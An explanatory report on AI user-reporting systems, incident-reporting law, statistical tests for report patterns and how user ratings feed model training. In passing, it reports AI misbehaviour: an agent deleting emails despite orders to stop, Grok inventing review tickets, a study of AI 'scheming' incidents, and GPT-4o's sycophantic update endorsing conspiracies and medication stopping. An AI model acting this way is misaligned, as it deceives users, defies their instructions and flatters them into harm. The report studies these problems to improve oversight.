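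It isn't settled what kind of service ChatGPT is under the DSA. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and custom GPTs. They put search engines in the same category, although it is unclear where search engines belong under the DSA. OpenAI already provides a form for Article 16 notices and includes ChatGPT, custom GPTs and its search function in its DSA reports.

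On August 31, 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold for this designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT search had about 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to children and to users' mental well-being. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on search, and many ChatGPT conversations don't involve searching the web. They think the chat function could still fall within the risk assessment as a "related system".

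The designation could also help outsiders find out what happens to reports. Approved researchers will be able to request data about serious risks and how well OpenAI's safeguards work. They could ask how many reports of self-harm advice OpenAI received, how long the reviews took and what changed afterwards. That would be much more informative than the replies one user receives, though OpenAI might dispute whether the request covers ordinary chats.

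### Reporting the most serious incidents

Other laws cover serious incidents, and mostly require companies to report them to governments. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A death caused by a model's painkiller advice could qualify, and the developer might learn of it from a report by the user's family.

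Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models agree to help users and other outsiders report serious incidents, including by telling them which channels exist. If a model was involved in someone's death, the developer should send the AI Office an initial report within ten days of finding out. Signing is voluntary, but the duty in the Act also applies to companies that don't sign.

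California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The reporter gives the date of the incident, describes what happened and explains why it qualifies.

Very few reports would qualify. The law mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, and some deaths or injuries from stolen models or a loss of control. Dangerous advice to one person would normally not qualify, even if the person died.

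| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 16 | Hosting services accept notices of illegal content, confirm receipt and explain the outcome | In force since February 2024 |
| DSA, very large services | OpenAI assesses and reduces serious risks from ChatGPT search | Compliance due by January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the AI Office | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
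| EU code of practice | Signatories help outsiders report serious incidents | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | The state accepts reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public | In force since January 2026 |

The AI Act's separate incident rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, take effect later. None of the AI-specific rules in the table requires a developer to reply to an ordinary user who reports a harmful but lawful answer. FLARE-AI doesn't fill this gap, because Longpre and colleagues didn't design it to produce official reports for regulators.

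### Whether companies would rather not know

The DSA's rule on legal knowledge could give a company a reason to discourage reports. If a company's store contains 50 illegal chatbots it doesn't know about, the company is protected from liability for all of them until someone sends a convincing notice about one. It then has to investigate. A cynical company might hide the reporting form, or encourage people to report a breach of its own policy instead, since such a report may trigger fewer legal duties.

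Regulators have taken this possibility seriously on social media. Verfassungsblog's *Follow Me to Unregulated Waters!* (2024) argues that some major platforms failed to implement the rules on notices properly, and mentions proceedings the European Commission had opened against Meta partly over its reporting tools. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it unnecessarily difficult to report illegal content.

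OpenAI's request that users name the law the content breaks could also put people off, since most couldn't do it. Answering is optional and may help reviewers, but a person who has just seen a scam might reasonably assume that the form is meant for people with legal training.

The DSA discourages deliberate ignorance in several ways. It requires the reporting system to be easy to find and use, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Companies also don't lose their protection from liability merely because they search for illegal content themselves in good faith. If they find some, or receive a valid notice, they can keep the protection by acting promptly.

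A company usually loses little by promptly removing a public chatbot, so it may have more reason to remove too much than to avoid receiving reports. OpenAI, for example, would lose very little by taking down a lawful chatbot but could be sued for leaving up an illegal one. The DSA's requirements to explain decisions and let people challenge them give the creator some protection, but only after the chatbot has been removed.

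Companies have a stronger reason to avoid detailed reports about outputs, because a harmful answer can be expensive to fix. A file of 500 similar complaints could also help an injured user prove in court that the company knew about the danger. Occidental Petroleum faced a similar problem with its leak inspections.

Article 16 doesn't solve this for lawful but dangerous answers. Lawmakers could require providers to acknowledge reports of these answers and publish their review times. They could also stop courts from treating a report as proof of negligence if the provider investigated it within, say, 30 days and took reasonable action. A provider would then be safer investigating a report about a dangerous painkiller dose than avoiding such reports.

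## How separate reports become evidence and change the rules

If someone reports that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of painkiller, the transcript may prove that it happened once, but not how often it happens. If the model makes this mistake once in every 1,000 attempts, a reviewer who asks the same question 20 times has a 98% chance of getting 20 safe answers, and could easily dismiss the report as a fluke. But if a million people asked, the same model would give about 1,000 dangerous answers.

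Several similar reports are harder to dismiss than one. Suppose a provider normally receives two reports a week about painkiller doses, then receives ten in the week after a model update. If people report independently, chance alone would produce ten or more reports less than once in 20,000 weeks. The provider still doesn't know what is wrong, but it has a good reason to investigate.

Some faults, such as a recruitment model's bias against women, show up only when someone compares many cases.

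### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine such experiences. People affected by a particular AI system report problems to an administrator, who looks for patterns as the reports come in and acts when a pattern meets some condition. The administrator can be the company that makes the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

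| System | Who reports | Who administers | Result that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines in the US | Patients, doctors and manufacturers | Two government health agencies | A side effect appears in reports more often than expected | Further research and public warnings |
| AI that writes medical notes | Healthcare workers | The hospital system | The AI repeatedly makes a medically important error | Feedback to the developer and guidance for staff |
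| A bank's loan algorithm (hypothetical) | Loan applicants | A charity | One group suffers disproportionate harm | Gathering evidence for a discrimination case |
| ChatGPT (hypothetical) | Users | OpenAI | Dangerous behaviour is widespread | Return to an earlier model and review the testing |

Bug bounties usually deal with one fault at a time, and incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems. Neither is designed to find a pattern in how one system treats thousands of people.

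As the administrator of user reports, OpenAI can see when it changed a model and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore an embarrassing result. A charity in that role can publish the result or support a lawsuit, but it can't fix the model and may run out of money. For open-weight models that people run themselves, an outside administrator may be the only realistic option. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that these models and the agents built on them urgently need independent incident reporting.

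Someone has to combine separate reports to find the patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond to each one. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from such patterns. The vaccine system exists to find patterns, and health agencies have used it to discover several side effects.

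### What doctors reported about an AI scribe

The medical-notes example comes from a real study, *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), of software that listens to appointments and writes the doctor's notes. At a large US hospital system, 470 doctors used it for 50,123 appointments between June 2024 and October 2025. They could type a comment about each set of notes, and did so 467 times (0.93% of appointments).

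The researchers used software to group the comments by topic and set aside 77 unrelated to safety. The largest group among the remaining 390 contained 72 comments about medication errors, such as misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for gradually reducing a drug. Grouping the comments showed that medication errors were a recurring problem, which no single comment could have shown.

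Another 67 comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist sent a lot of feedback, so the number may not mean that the software is especially bad at it. Only 55 doctors commented, and one of them sent 151 comments, almost a third of the total. Counting how many doctors mention a problem, as well as how many comments do, would limit one person's influence.

The other 415 doctors sent nothing. They may have had no problems, or they may have corrected the notes without telling anyone. The 72 comments equal 0.14% of the 50,123 appointments, but that is how often doctors complained about medication errors, not how often the software made them. The hospital can still tell doctors to check medication instructions carefully, since that advice doesn't depend on the exact error rate.

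### A test for groups that suffer more harm

In the loan example, the administrator needs to know whether one group of applicants is worse off than the rest. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this, which compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system.

For example, a provider might collect reports of dangerous medical advice from speakers of ten languages. Polish speakers make up 10% of the people who ask medical questions, and the provider wants an alarm if they file more than 20% of the reports, twice that share. It accepts a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm about any of the ten groups.

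In the simpler version of the test, the alarm goes off when the number of reports from a group reaches:

**tβμ + ½√(2.07 × t × ln(k(2 + log₂t)² ÷ α))**

Here t is the total number of reports so far, μ is the group's share of users (0.1), β is the multiple of that share that matters to the provider (2), k is the number of groups (10) and α is the accepted chance of a false alarm (0.1). The first term, tβμ, is the number of reports the group would send at exactly twice its share. The rest is a margin for chance.

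| Reports so far | Polish reports at twice their share | Polish reports needed for an alarm | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 25 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 42 | 42% |
| 500 | 100 | 150 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 271 | 27% |

If Polish speakers send half of all reports, the provider gets an alarm after about 50 reports, but only after about 500 if they send 30%.

The safety margin is large because the provider checks after every report. With an ordinary statistical test, repeated checking eventually produces a false alarm by luck. This test keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 10% however long it runs. That 10% is split equally among the ten groups, giving each a 1% chance, a standard adjustment called a Bonferroni correction.

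The paper's other version, based on betting, is usually faster than this one. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that Polish speakers will send more than 20% of the reports. Each Polish report multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If Polish speakers send exactly 20%, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. A fair bet gives the gambler at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, so the provider can raise the alarm when the money reaches $100. If 13 of the first 26 reports are Polish, the gambler has about $114. The real test also adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

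Dai and colleagues tried the tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and looked for groups with more than twice their share of reports. The betting test would have raised an alarm about men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk.

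The researchers had an advantage in this test because they already knew which side effect to look for. In 2021, doctors first had to notice individual cases of myocarditis. A provider faces the same difficulty if nobody has thought to sort its reports by language.

### Unequal reporting and missing denominators

The 10% guarantee applies to who sends reports, not who is harmed. If dangerous answers are equally common in every language, but Polish speakers report 40% of theirs and everyone else reports 10%, Polish speakers will send 31% of the reports. The test would eventually raise an alarm even though the model is no more dangerous for them. The test could also miss a real difference. If Polish speakers get dangerous answers three times as often as other users but are a third as likely to report each one, their share of reports will look normal.

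The administrator can allow for this by assuming a limit on how unequal reporting is. Let b be the most that a group's number of reports per harmful incident could exceed the average, as a ratio. Then:

**the group's rate of harm ÷ the average rate of harm ≥ β ÷ b**

If a group sends at least 1.75 times its share of reports, and the limit b is 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. A provider can't tell from the reports alone whether 1.25 is the right limit, but it could estimate the limit by reviewing a random sample of conversations in each language and checking how many of the harmful ones users had reported.

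Dai and colleagues also simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, using US data that showed which rejected applicants had healthy finances. When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports to find a group with more than 1.2 times its share of reports. The groups it found first were refused without apparent justification 1.70 times as often as average. When applicants with the worst finances complained most, the test needed 403 reports, and the rate of apparently unjustified refusals in the groups it found first was 1.65 times the average.

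A faster but approximate test did much worse in one of the simulations. With the same misleading pattern of complaints and a threshold of 1.6 times a group's share, the groups it flagged were only 1.05 times as likely as average to suffer such refusals. An administrator who acted on that result could have accused a bank of discrimination on very weak evidence.

These calculations also need a denominator, meaning the number of people or conversations in which the harm could have occurred. If users send 300 complaints about a model with 30 million users and 100 about a model with 1 million, the second model has the higher complaint rate, at 100 per million users compared with 10. Even then, nobody can tell which model is more dangerous without knowing how willing each model's users are to report.

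The denominator also has to fit the harm. Reports of dangerous painkiller advice should be divided by the number of medical questions, not the number of all conversations. Otherwise, a model that doctors use heavily may look worse than one that people mostly use to write poems. Providers can estimate these numbers from their own records, but outsiders usually can't.

### Estimating the violations that everyone misses

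Providers could compare user reports with a classifier's findings to estimate how many violations they miss. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Say that in one month, users correctly report 200 public chatbots that violate a provider's policy. The classifier finds 500, including 100 of those that users reported. Users therefore found 20% of the chatbots that the classifier found. If they found 20% of all the others too, their 200 reports are a fifth of the total:

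**total = 200 × 500 ÷ 100 = 1,000**

Together, users and the classifier found 600 different chatbots, so about 400 remain undiscovered.

This works only if chatbots the classifier finds are no more or less likely to be reported than the others. In practice, users and classifiers probably both notice the obvious cases. If another 2,000 violating chatbots were so subtle that neither users nor the classifier detected them, the three counts would stay the same, and the provider would still estimate a total of 1,000 when there were actually 3,000. Using past reports to train the classifier could make this worse, because the classifier would learn to find what users already find.

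The estimate can also be too high. OpenAI checks custom GPTs before they enter its public store, so visitors can't report the ones it blocks. If early removals cut the overlap in the example from 100 chatbots to 10, and the other counts stayed the same, the estimate would rise to 10,000. A provider could avoid this by having the classifier record its findings on a random sample of low-risk chatbots without removing them.

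Outsiders can't do this calculation from a proactive rate, because the rate credits each violation only to whoever found it first. They would need to know how many violations users and the classifier both found. Even with that number, the estimate would be meaningless for private misuse, because users report it so rarely that the overlap would be close to zero. Staff could estimate those violations better by labeling a random sample of conversations, but they would have to read private conversations and would need a huge sample to find very rare violations.

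### Public posts as evidence

Many people complain about AI on social media without contacting the provider. Researchers can collect these posts without the provider's cooperation. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this in *Scheming in the wild*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal its users or developers don't want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

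Researchers collected 3.39 million posts from X that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a conversation. One language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420. A more capable model then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and these described 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

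In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. In another, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, claimed over several months that a user's suggested corrections to xAI's online encyclopedia were in a review queue, and made up ticket numbers and deadlines. It had no access to such a queue. A user who complains to a chatbot about its behaviour may similarly believe they have reported the problem when nobody at the company has heard about it.

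About three quarters of the incidents scored 5, a moderate score, which means the post contained clear evidence but was incomplete, concerned something fairly minor or raised some doubts about credibility. Screenshots can be faked, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions. The posts are still good evidence that agents sometimes do what they describe outside laboratory tests.

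User reports can show that models misbehave, but they are much weaker evidence of how often. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that appeared to describe such behaviour rose only by a factor of 1.7. Greater interest in the subject therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. But several popular agents came out during those months, so people may have been using agents more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the denominator needed to tell whether the models had become more likely to misbehave.

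According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the observatory continuing this work recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. If its method hasn't changed, the count hasn't risen steadily, because June was well below the 319 incidents recorded in the month to March 12.

Public posts can also give early warning of a change that nobody was looking for. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Their monitoring method could have detected the trend by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem.

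However, people post about what they find worth sharing. Posts about programming became less common, probably because using ChatGPT for it was no longer surprising or because programmers had moved to other forums. A fall in complaints about a fault could likewise mean that users have got used to it. OpenAI researchers found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. This is consistent with the Reddit trend, because a small share of messages can matter a great deal to the people who send them.

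Reports spread most easily when the problem is funny, shocking or easy to show in a screenshot. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after users complained on X about the chatbot's excessive flattery. Around the same time, Reddit users described relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, and OpenAI responded less decisively. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on X made it obvious how many people had noticed the flattery, while the Reddit posts looked like separate personal stories. This problem was also harder to fix, since OpenAI couldn't simply go back to the previous version.

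### When complaints lead to changes

Companies often say they listen to feedback, but this is hard to check. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* notes that Anthropic calls its usage policy a "living document", but users can't learn from that phrase whether their reports have ever changed the policy. Better evidence would include the old rule, the new rule and an explanation linking the change to particular complaints.

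Anthropic's change to its rules on politics comes close to being an example of user reports changing a provider's rules. Anthropic used to prohibit people from using its products to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to lobby officials. In August 2025, it announced narrower rules that took effect on September 15. Anthropic said users had told it the blanket ban was too broad. Neowin reports that users had complained that the ban limited legitimate research and writing, and that the new rules instead target deceptive or disruptive political uses.

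It isn't clear how many users complained, or whether they used a feedback form or spoke to Anthropic's sales staff. They were also asking for more freedom, not reporting violations. People who want to use Claude for political work have a strong reason to complain about a strict rule, while voters who might be misled by the results may not use Claude at all. A provider that relies on its users' complaints to decide which rules to change will tend to hear more about rules that are too strict than about rules that are too loose.

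The link between complaints and changes is clearer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In spring 2026, users complained for about six weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three causes, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains. LeadDev gives the dates:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent respond faster.
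- On March 26, a bug began to delete the agent's earlier reasoning during a session, which made it forgetful.
- On April 16, a new instruction limited how much the agent could write between steps, which made its code worse.

Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, but at first couldn't easily distinguish them from the usual complaints. Neither its staff's own use of the product nor its tests initially reproduced the problems users had noticed. Anthropic had resolved all three problems by April 20.

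The causes were hard to find partly because each affected different users at different times. If 2% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and a bug doubles that rate in a tenth of sessions, the overall rate rises only to 2.2%, which a provider could easily mistake for normal variation. If the provider compared the affected sessions with the rest, it would find complaint rates of 4% and 2%. Sorting complaints by date, version and settings can therefore reveal a fault that is hard to see in the overall rate.

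A single public complaint can also be enough to prompt a change. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention an incident, first reported on X, that forced the software company Replit to update its AI agent. The incident attracted a lot of attention, so the pressure on Replit may have mattered as much as the evidence.

Outside organisations that collect user reports have had mixed results. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation asked YouTube users to install a browser extension and report videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people in non-English-speaking countries were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. According to Dai and colleagues, FairFare, which combines pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped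 drivers organise and influenced legislation.

None of these cases shows that reports sent through an AI provider's safety form changed its usage policy. Such changes may have happened without anyone outside the company knowing. For each change, a provider could publish how many reports prompted it, when it took effect, and how many similar reports arrived per million conversations before and after.

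## How user reports and ratings enter training

A provider can use reports and ratings to change how a model behaves without changing the provider's rules. If a user reports an answer that recommends a dangerous painkiller dose, the provider can use the conversation to train a classifier that blocks similar answers, or turn it into a test for the next model. The provider can also train the model on users' ratings to give more answers like the ones they approved of. A thumbs-up then affects the model as much as a complaint does, although the user who gave it wasn't reporting anything.

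For any of this, the provider has to keep the conversation and have the right to use it.

### What a rating gives the provider

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let users keep ordinary chats out of training, but sending any of them feedback on a conversation overrides that choice for that conversation.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

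Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception for Claude. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train models on it after removing the link to the user's identity. For people who don't allow training, Anthropic normally keeps conversations for 30 days, so rating one can extend its retention to as long as five years. Files in a connected service such as Google Drive are excluded unless the user copied their contents into the chat. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the five-year period took effect on October 8, 2025, postponed from September 28.

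Google's exception can cover more than the rated conversation. Under the October 2026 version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google normally stores chats for 72 hours when users turn off the "Keep activity" setting. If these users send feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats and can use them to improve its models.

| Service | Training on ordinary chats | Effect of sending feedback | Retention of feedback |
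|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user's setting allows it | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation | Up to 5 years |
| Claude for businesses and developers | Not by default | Same, but owners of Team and Enterprise plans can turn off rating | Up to 5 years |
| ChatGPT for individuals | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | No period given |
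| OpenAI's developer platform | Not by default | The organisation must first allow members to share feedback | No period given |
| Gemini Apps | If "Keep activity" is on | With the setting off, Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Up to 3 years |

Anthropic's terms of service are firmer than its help page. *Model Training Opt-Out Exception*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause under which Anthropic "will use" feedback and conversations it flags for safety review for training, even if the user has opted out. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, noted both exceptions when Anthropic announced the switch to an opt-out model.

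Under these terms, the people who care most about privacy give up the most when they report. Someone who turned off training because she discusses her health with ChatGPT can't use the rating button to flag a dangerous dose without letting OpenAI train on the rest of the conversation. Staff need to see the conversation to check her report, but they could do that without training on it. A separate tick box would let her ask for a review and refuse training.

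### Training a classifier on confirmed reports

If a reviewer confirms that the fake-bank chatbot was writing scam messages, they can label the conversation as fraud and mark the messages that break the policy. If the provider instead treated every report as correct, a classifier trained on the reports would learn what users dislike or want removed, which isn't always what the rules prohibit.

Staff also need harmless examples that look similar, such as a real bank's warning about suspicious payments. Without them, the classifier might learn to flag any message that asks a customer to check an account.

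How staff add the new examples depends on the classifier. Anthropic uses versions of Claude, some of which it has trained further on examples, while others only follow written instructions. For the latter, staff could describe the new scam in the instructions without any training.

User reports are only one source of training examples. Anthropic may also train its Safeguards Team's models on conversations it flags for safety review. Google says it uses Gemini data to update its safety classifiers, among other things, and that feedback helps it detect unsafe requests and responses.

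Before using the new classifier, the provider has to check whether it blocks too much. In an invented example, a million conversations mention banks and 1,000 of them are scams:

| Classifier | Scams caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 600 | About 1,000 (0.1%) |
| New version | 800 | About 5,000 (0.5%) |

The new version catches 200 more scams but also blocks about 4,000 more harmless conversations, or 20 for each additional scam. If staff tested it only on confirmed reports, they would see the additional scams it catches but not the harmless conversations it blocks. They could instead run it on live conversations without letting it block anything, and read a sample of what it would have blocked.

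Complaints about wrongly blocked answers are useful for training the classifier because they supply harmless examples that it gets wrong. Anthropic said in its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that training on users' data would make its detection more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

### Testing the next model

A classifier can stop a dangerous answer about painkillers from reaching the user, but the model will keep producing it. Staff can turn a user's report of the answer into a test that checks whether a new model has the same fault.

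A pharmacist might write down what a safe answer has to include, and staff could then rephrase the user's question in several hundred ways. They would run these questions on the current model and each new candidate to measure how often each one fails. If the current model gives a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers, a candidate would need to give about 3,000 safe answers in a row before staff could be 95% confident that it does better.

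A model could pass all of these tests by refusing to discuss painkillers, so the tests also need questions that the model should answer, such as what the normal dose is for a healthy adult. Staff should keep the test questions out of training, because a model trained on them may pass them but fail new ones.

A test prevents a faulty release only if failing it can block the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company checked ChatGPT updates at the time by running fixed sets of questions, asking experts to try the model, carrying out safety tests and giving the candidate to a small number of users. The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered risks from malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Even if a user's report had been turned into one of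 these tests, a model that failed it could still have been released.

### Rewarding the model for good ratings

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a scoring system rates them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores often come from a reward model, which predicts how a person would judge an answer. Companies have traditionally trained reward models on the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines, but they can also use the ratings users leave in the product.

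A reviewer confirms a report before it becomes a label or a test, but a thumbs-up can affect the reward without anyone examining it. Google also has human reviewers suggest better answers for the model to learn from. This takes more work, but it means a person has at least considered what a good answer would be.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on user ratings. Users of Meta's chatbot could put a heart, called a Love reaction, on an answer. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, 10% of which had received a heart, to predict the chance that a new answer would get one. They then trained a chatbot to score well on this reward model and two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

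The balance between such scores can decide what the model learns. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on a company's main measure of quality and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9:

| Weight on thumbs-up | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The flattering answer scores higher once ratings make up more than a third of the total weight. If two separate changes each moved 20% of the weight to ratings, either would look safe when tested alone, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

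### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter people or tell them what they want to hear. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

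OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Results on the fixed tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users had liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to Dai and colleagues, users complained online that ChatGPT was agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Some had received these answers in ordinary use, while others wrote absurd or dangerous prompts to see what the model would endorse.

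By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

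User feedback helped cause the fault and also helped reveal it. Ratings were part of the training, and positive reactions then persuaded OpenAI to release the model. If people tend to approve of flattering answers, testing whether they like the model will favour the same flattery as the training. The online complaints worked better because users showed what the model had said and explained why it was dangerous. Dai and colleagues consider these complaints essential to discovering the fault. OpenAI is less specific, saying that it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback.

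It isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said the ratings had probably amplified the problem, and that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases. A comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings would have given a much better answer, but OpenAI didn't publish one.

The company promised several changes:

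- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if users liked the model.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to expert testers' impressions.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try an update first.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on feedback.

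The last promise is probably the hardest to keep. Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from individual answers than hearts are. People may also keep using a chatbot because it flatters them.

### When feedback improves a model

Explicit ratings are rare. Users put hearts on about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages, so collecting the 100,000 hearts in the training data would take about 100 million messages.

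Written reactions are much more common. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, researchers read 109 real conversations and marked every message in which the user reacted to the previous answer. Such reactions made up more than half of users' messages later in the conversations, and few were positive. The researchers counted rephrased requests and questions about missing details as negative feedback, so most of these reactions weren't complaints about harm.

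This feedback was hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, detected only 36% of it, and 39% of the messages it labeled as feedback were not feedback.

The researchers then tested whether the feedback could improve two small open-weight models. One approach simply encouraged answers like those users had praised and discouraged answers like those they had criticised. Other approaches used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers for the small models to imitate. These are the results for one of the small models, Vicuna-7B, after training on conversations from a public collection called WildChat:

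| Training | Score on short questions (MT-Bench) | Score on harder questions (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praise and criticism only | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to criticism | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that took the criticism into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the criticism produced the best model for short questions and the worst for harder ones. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the harder questions already contain clear instructions, which a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow less closely.

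The other small model, Mistral-7B, also did worse on the harder questions when its training used the criticism than when it imitated answers to random requests. Training it on WildChat users' praise and criticism alone helped, but much less than training it to imitate GPT-4o-mini.

Much of the improvement in these experiments came from a stronger model's answers, which is little help to a company that already has the strongest model. The experiments also used old, small models, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how current ones would perform. But the experiments suggest that criticism is more useful for finding a bad answer than for deciding what should replace it. For the painkiller report, a pharmacist should write the correct answer even if the user has suggested one.

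A newer approach ignores unclear reactions. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) studies a small model that learns from feedback while in use. A language model first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. If the verdict is clear, the language model scores the answer 100, 80, 20 or 0.

This would stop a polite "thanks for trying" from counting as approval. It wouldn't prevent flattery, because users delighted by a flattering answer express their approval very clearly.

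*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users' reactions contain information that language models miss. If so, a provider that avoids noisy user feedback by having another model judge the answers would lose that information. Consistent with this, Claude Code users noticed problems that Anthropic's own tests initially failed to reproduce.

### What models learn from approval

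Han and colleagues measured the effect of giving hearts more weight. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in this weight, and randomly assigned each user to one. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
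| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,097 in one version and 1,280 in another. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

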